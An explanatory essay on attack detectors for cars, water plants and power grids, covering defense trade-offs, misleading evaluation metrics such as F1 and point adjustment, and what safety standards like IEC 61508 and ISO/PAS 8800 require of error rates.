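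In another of their examples, the best defense is partly random. A monitor raises a false alarm in half of harmless cases and catches 75 percent of real attacks. If its owner always trusts it, an attacker who wants to maximize its errors can make it wrong half the time by never attacking. If the owner instead acts on four out of five alarms, chosen at random, both error rates become 40 percent, and the attacker gains nothing by changing how often to attack. This guarantee is useful for a network monitor, but few people would accept a brake that ignores one alarm in five.

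### What each defense gives up

The most obvious defense against a phantom is to require a second sensor to confirm it. Sensors under attack don't fail by chance, as the relays that vote on a power line do, so the protection depends on how many sensors the attacker has to fool.

| Rule for responding | Sensors to fool for a false alarm | Sensors to fool for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors is enough | 1 | 2 |
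| Both sensors must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Any two of three must agree | 2 | 2 |

Requiring both camera and radar to detect a pedestrian would probably have stopped the Tesla from braking for a projected one. It would also let an attacker hide a real pedestrian by blinding either sensor. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree is less vulnerable to this, but an attacker can still target two sensors together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes spoofing camera and lidar in coordination so that they falsely agree.

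Nassi and colleagues instead check the camera's detections with four small neural networks, which judge an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, this filter recognized 99.4 percent of phantoms and never rejected a real object. Those results don't rule out mistakes on the road, where rejecting a real pedestrian as a phantom would be dangerous because the braking system would miss the person.

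Ganiuly and colleagues required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could brake hard, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7 percent. At ten frames a second, this rule would have prevented hard braking for the billboard's stop sign, which would have appeared in at most two frames. It does not help against a phantom that stays visible longer, and like any rule that waits for confirmation, it delays the response to real obstacles.

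Engineers can also limit how often a detector may act automatically. If the water plant allows its detector to block three commands a day, an attacker who provokes 100 false alarms stops three genuine commands instead of 100. But the attacker can use up the three blocks with false alarms and then send a forged command, which the detector will no longer stop. An operator can check any further alarms, but only if there aren't too many to handle, and the attacker controls how many arrive. Separate limits for each pump help if the attacker can't trigger false alarms on all of them.

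*CAN Disabler* (2026) limits how often a car's units can send messages, using hardware in each unit. The hardware discards any message that the unit tries to send too soon after its last one, which would keep a hijacked unit from flooding the network. It does not restrict the first message, and it could discard a legitimate message that has to go out early.

Gentler responses make each false alarm less harmful, but attackers can still exploit them. In Ganiuly and colleagues' simulation, slowing the car whenever its detections became unstable reduced collisions after induced misses from 27.3 to 9.4 percent of highway-following runs, but increased average travel time by 6.8 percent. An attacker who only wants to slow traffic can do so by making detections flicker, though this is far less harmful than a crash. With all the safeguards on, false emergency braking fell by 54.1 percent, less than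 with the three-frame rule alone, perhaps because the safeguards partly work against each other. Delay is a bigger problem where harm happens quickly. If the water plant holds a suspicious command for a minute while someone checks it, a false alarm causes a one-minute delay, but the hold must cover every command that could do damage within that time.

Making a shutdown reversible has a similar drawback. A car's control unit that reconnects automatically after bus-off recovers from an attack, but if it is broken, it disrupts the network again. Cho and Shin proposed that a unit reset itself only when it has 16 consecutive errors and another unit successfully sends a message under the victim's identifier while the victim's own message fails. A wiring fault can cause the errors, but it does not make another unit send messages under the victim's identifier. In their test, the reset kept the victim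 running. They rejected random delays between messages, which would make the attack harder to time, because urgent messages could miss their deadlines.

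## How evaluations report errors and what they leave out

Engineers choosing a detector rely heavily on published tests, but most tests report measures that reveal little about the consequences of the detector's errors. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 609 papers on intrusion detectors for industrial plants, published up to 2021. Measures that score each message or moment separately, such as accuracy, precision, recall and F1, made up 89.8 percent of the measures used. Only 48 papers gave the detection delay, and 157 gave no figures. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall included no measure that depends on harmless cases, so a detector that raised the alarm constantly would have received perfect scores in those papers.

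### Two detectors with the same F1

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Suppose two detectors watch the hypothetical water plant for ten days, and each makes 14,400 decisions, one a minute. Attackers strike ten times, for an hour each time. Each detector flags 480 of the 600 attack minutes and also flags 120 harmless minutes, so both have an F1 of 0.8 and an accuracy of 98.3 percent.

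| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes flagged in each attack | the last 48 | the first 48 |
| Detection delay | 12 minutes | under a minute |
| False alarms in ten days | one, lasting two hours | 120, lasting a minute each |
| False alarms per day | 0.1 | 12 |

If a forged command triples a chemical dose and the overdosed water leaves the plant within ten minutes, detector A's alarm comes too late. Detector B's alarm comes in time, but B also raises twelve false alarms a day. Checking them at fifteen minutes each takes three hours, and if B could stop the pumps, it would stop them unnecessarily each time. A third detector that flagged eight of the ten attacks from start to finish and missed the other two entirely would also have an F1 of 0.8.

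F1 and accuracy depend only on how many minutes fall into each cell of the confusion matrix, so shuffling the minutes would not change them. Shuffling would not change AUC either. AUC was also nearly the same for the three relay detectors, although they missed very different numbers of faults.

F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. Both detectors wrongly flag about 0.87 percent of harmless minutes. If the plant suffered one hour-long attack each year, each detector would wrongly flag about 4,570 minutes and correctly flag 48. F1 would fall from 0.8 to 0.02, although the detectors had not changed. F1 also gives a false positive and a false negative the same weight, which is rarely right for a machine that acts on its alarms.

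### What industrial tests report

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 83 datasets, drawing on 18 earlier surveys and comparative studies. Papers in this field usually report accuracy and F1, and sometimes AUC. They rarely report detection delay, false alarms per unit of time or alerts per attack. The review's tallies describe the 18 studies, not individual detector papers. Only two of the 18 fully covered how researchers set thresholds, eight didn't address it, and none reported a test on a continuous data stream like a working plant's.

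Some researchers choose the threshold on the same data they use for the final test. Suppose the highest-scoring harmless command in a test scores 0.71 and the lowest-scoring forged one scores 0.73. A threshold of 0.72 gives a perfect result, but only because the researcher chose it after seeing the scores. A harmless command the next month might score 0.80 and be flagged as forged. Kampourakis and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on separate data and fixing it before the final test.

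Randomly splitting sensor records into training and test sets causes a similar problem. Readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so the detector trains on close copies of the test cases. Splitting by date avoids most of this, as long as no time window spans the boundary.

Better measures alone would not be enough, because many datasets lack the information needed to calculate them. Few datasets include the exact start and end times of each attack, which are needed to calculate detection delay. Labeled start times can also fall after the process has begun to drift, so an early warning counts as a false alarm, as happened with the detector that flagged a pump before its pipe burst. Only 15.7 percent of the datasets come from systems in real operation. About half cover connected devices or ordinary computer networks and contain no data on a plant's controllers or physical processes.

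### How point adjustment flatters weak detectors

Counting every moment separately gives long attacks too much weight. In the recordings from SWaT, a water treatment testbed that many researchers use, one attack accounts for 63 percent of the attack data. Lamberts and colleagues found that a detector that missed this attack had poor recall even though it caught most of the others.

Since 2018 many researchers have used a correction called point adjustment, which credits a detector with flagging an entire attack if it flags any moment of it. The reasoning is that one alert may be enough for an operator to react in time. But a single hit can then count as hundreds of successes, while each false alarm still counts only once.

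Suppose a recording has 10,000 time windows, 500 of which belong to one long attack, and a program flags 1 percent of windows at random. On average it flags 5 attack windows and 95 harmless ones. Its F1 is about 0.02, which is appropriately low for guessing. The program has a 99 percent chance of flagging at least one attack window, and if it does, point adjustment counts all 500 as detected. Precision then rises to 84 percent, recall to 100 percent and F1 to 0.91.

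Adjustment also raises the scores of real detectors. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the same predictions have an F1 of 0.32 before adjustment and 0.85 after it. A published detector with an F1 of 0.85 may therefore be worse than random alarms, and a reader can't tell unless the paper also gives the unadjusted F1 or the score for random alarms.

One remedy is to count each attack once. The random program then has 1 success and 95 false alarms, and its F1 falls back to 0.02. Sørbø and Ruocco's *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes other variants that give credit only if the detector flags some minimum share of the attack or raises the alarm within the first few windows. If the limit is ten windows, the random program has only about a 10 percent chance of success. The time limit also takes some account of delay, which most measures handle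 badly, according to *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025).

The replacements also have weaknesses. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) ran programs with no detection skill on 250 recordings that each contain one anomaly, and counted how often they scored at least 90 percent as high as the best of six real detectors. They rarely did with a single try. But researchers often train a model several times and publish the best run, so Lyu also gave the unskilled programs several tries and kept the best.

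| Measure | Recordings where one random try came close to the best real detector | Same, best of 41 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (gives credit for alarms near an attack) | 11% | 98% |
| AUC | 4% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 8% |

When a recording contains only one anomaly, a random ranking sometimes puts it near the top by luck and gets a high AUC. Precision stays close to the base rate however lucky the ranking, so the precision-recall measure is much harder to inflate. Lamberts and colleagues independently found that an alarm that went off at random half the time beat two published detectors on affiliation F1. The precision-recall measure is the safest of the three, but it leaves out how many separate alarms an operator would receive and how late they would come.

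### Alarms that stay on for hours

Many datasets contain one recording of normal operation and another with attacks. A detector can score well on them by telling the two recordings apart, without recognizing an attack. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested for this on data from a laboratory plant in which real controllers ran a simulated chemical reactor. The normal recording lasted 52 hours, and the attack recording lasted 21 hours and included 32 labeled attacks. The data came from the operators' computer, the controllers, the network messages and the physical measurements.

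They first compared the normal recording with the part of the attack recording before the first attack. Their detectors should have found no difference, since neither contained an attack. But the AUC for the three computer-related sources was between 0.944 and 0.998, which means the detectors told the two apart almost perfectly.

Comparing the attacks with quiet periods from the same recording lowered the AUC for every source. It fell by as much as 0.54 for a combination of the three computer-related sources. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the result was at most 0.46, no better than guessing. The network messages had looked like the best single source, but the physical measurements were best in this fairer comparison.

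Ozbek and colleagues also measured how long the alarms lasted. They combined all four sources and set the threshold so that 1.4 percent of the normal data would exceed it. In the attack recording, the alarm was on for 93 to 95 percent of the time outside the labeled attacks. The detector caught 96.3 percent of attacks if any overlap with an alarm counts as a detection, but an alarm that is almost always on will overlap nearly every attack. When each alarm could count for only one attack, the detection rate fell to 12.3 percent. Each test had 1.3 alarms on average, and the longest alarm lasted 3.8 hours.

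The 12.3 percent comes from a deliberately strict way of counting. A single alarm that lasts through a series of related attacks may be what an operator needs, and Ozbek and colleagues don't recommend this way of counting for every purpose. They also don't count every alarm outside the labeled attacks as false, because an attack's effects can continue after it ends. The time spent in alarm is more informative, because no operator could use an alarm that is on for more than 90 percent of the day.

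The test also showed that a false-alarm budget of 1.4 percent on one recording did not hold on another from the same plant. The threshold was unstable even within a single recording. When the researchers redrew the sample of normal data used to set it, the combination of computer-related sources was in alarm for between 13 and 94 percent of the non-attack time.

These results come from one laboratory plant. On a second dataset, the difference between the two comparisons was much smaller, and for two of four attack files the direction of the difference depended on which normal recording the researchers used. The problem may therefore be mild in many datasets, but researchers have to check whether it is in theirs.

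### Training a detector on the cost of running a grid

Even with better reporting, readers still have to work out the consequences of the errors. Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations*, tried to account for those consequences when training an attack detector for power grids.

The researchers' detector is a logistic regression. Each miss and false alarm carries a penalty, and each case in the data belongs to one generator. One program adds up each generator's penalties, converts the totals into shares that sum to one, multiplies each share by a scaling factor and adds the result to that generator's cost per unit of power. A second program then finds the cheapest way for the generators to meet demand. The researchers retrain the detector 100 times, each time multiplying every input by its weight from the previous round,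 and keep the detector from the round with the lowest total cost.

The best saving was 0.19983 percent on one dataset and 0.074 percent on the other. These small figures don't measure money that a grid would save, because the total cost includes the penalties, and the researchers chose the penalties and the scaling factor that gave the lowest total. On the first dataset, the best saving rose from 0.00046 percent with a scaling factor of 1 to 0.00448 percent with a factor of 10, a nearly proportional increase that one would expect if the saving were almost entirely in the penalties.

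Converting the penalties into shares causes a more basic problem that the paper doesn't discuss. If the detector made half as many errors on every generator, the shares and the cost would stay the same. But the cost can fall if the same number of errors shifts toward a generator that supplies less power. Suppose one generator supplies 90 units and another 10. The cost is 50 times the scaling factor if the errors are split evenly, but only 10 times if they all occur on the smaller generator.

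The grid's cost is also used only to choose which round to keep, not to train the detector. Each round trains the detector on the attack labels in the ordinary way. The candidates include the original detector, so the reported cost can't be higher than the original detector's. Picking the best of 100 rounds is bound to find some improvement if the rounds differ at all, much as Lyu's random programs improved with more tries.

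A convincing evaluation would have to simulate the effects of errors. A false alarm might make the operator ignore a generator's readings or take it offline, and a miss might let forged readings lead to a bad schedule. The cost would then consist of fuel, damaged equipment and customers without power. The researchers would set those costs beforehand from outside sources, try a range of values, and tune the detector on different data from the final test. They would also need to compare the detector with a simple baseline, such as the same detector with its threshold set by the cost formula. If the trained detector still saved 0.2 percent of real operating costs, a large utility could save a good deal of money.

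### What safety standards require

Engineers who build protective equipment already work to numerical limits, although mostly for one of the two errors. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that each level is a target probability of dangerous failure. The target is the probability of failing when needed for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for equipment that acts continuously.

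The table gives the targets for equipment that rarely has to act. For each target, it also gives the number of independent real events a classifier would have to detect without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it meets the target.

| Safety integrity level | Failures to act must be below | Events needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
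| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The most common version of the SWaT water-treatment recordings contains 36 attacks. Catching all of them would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 8 percent. That is barely enough for the lowest safety integrity level, which allows a safety function to fail on up to 10 percent of demands. This limit covers the sensor, software and valve together, so the classifier's misses can account for only part of that 10 percent.

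IEC 61508 classifies a fault that triggers the protection needlessly as a "safe failure" and sets no limit on how often it may happen. One of its design measures, the safe failure fraction, improves when a larger share of a device's failures are "safe". Treating a needless stop as safe makes sense for a press, but less sense for a car in a live lane or a pump that supplies a town. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips but lets them choose the number.

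None of these limits was written for learned software. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three higher levels. A new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Draft text published by BSI, the British standards body, extends the standard's scope to some kinds of AI. For those that existing methods can't fully handle, it refers to additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope text sets no error rate for a learned component.

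Researchers have suggested ways to set a limit on an AI component's errors. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving the AI a share of the permitted rate of dangerous failures, but warns that classification errors must be weighted by importance, not just counted. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) borrows a method from a standard for safety sensors. The method combines the permitted rate of dangerous failures with how often the machine needs the safety function. If a robot is allowed one dangerous failure per million hours and people enter its path ten times an hour, it can miss at most one entry in ten million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million independent entries without a miss.

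Car standards cover needless action more fully. ISO 26262, which *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes as the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, deals with faults in electronics. A camera system can mistake a shadow for a truck without having a fault, so a second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or sensing isn't good enough. Under this approach, needless braking and failing to brake are separate hazards. Manufacturers must set acceptance criteria for the hazards they identify and show that the car meets them.

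ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both car standards to AI. Manufacturers following it derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage the training data and build an argument that the result is safe. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a universal miss rate or false-alarm rate, so acceptable rates can sensibly differ between a parking aid and a highway pilot. But two manufacturers can also meet the same standard with very different error rates, and the public usually doesn't learn what those rates are.

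### What a useful test would report

Kampourakis and colleagues recommend adding false alarms per unit of time, detection delay and alarms per attack to the usual measures. An engineer could estimate the consequences of a detector's errors from a test that reported the following:

- The number of false actions per hour of operation, or per trip for a car, counting separate alarms instead of time windows, and the length of the test.
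- The share of real events missed at a false-alarm budget that the researchers fixed in advance, with the threshold set on separate data. The report should give the number of events and the false-alarm rate that the detector actually had in the final test.
- The delay between the start of an event and the alarm, including the slowest cases, and the time available before harm occurs. Detector A's delay of 12 minutes would be harmless for a slow leak.
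- The response that the researchers assumed, such as an alert, a blocked command, braking or a shutdown, and how long it takes.
- The cost of each error and of each correct response, as a range, together with who pays it. If the best detector or threshold changes within the range, the report should give the point at which it changes.
- The source of the data: a working plant, a testbed or a simulator, whether the normal and attack data come from the same recording, and how much more common the events are in the test than in service.
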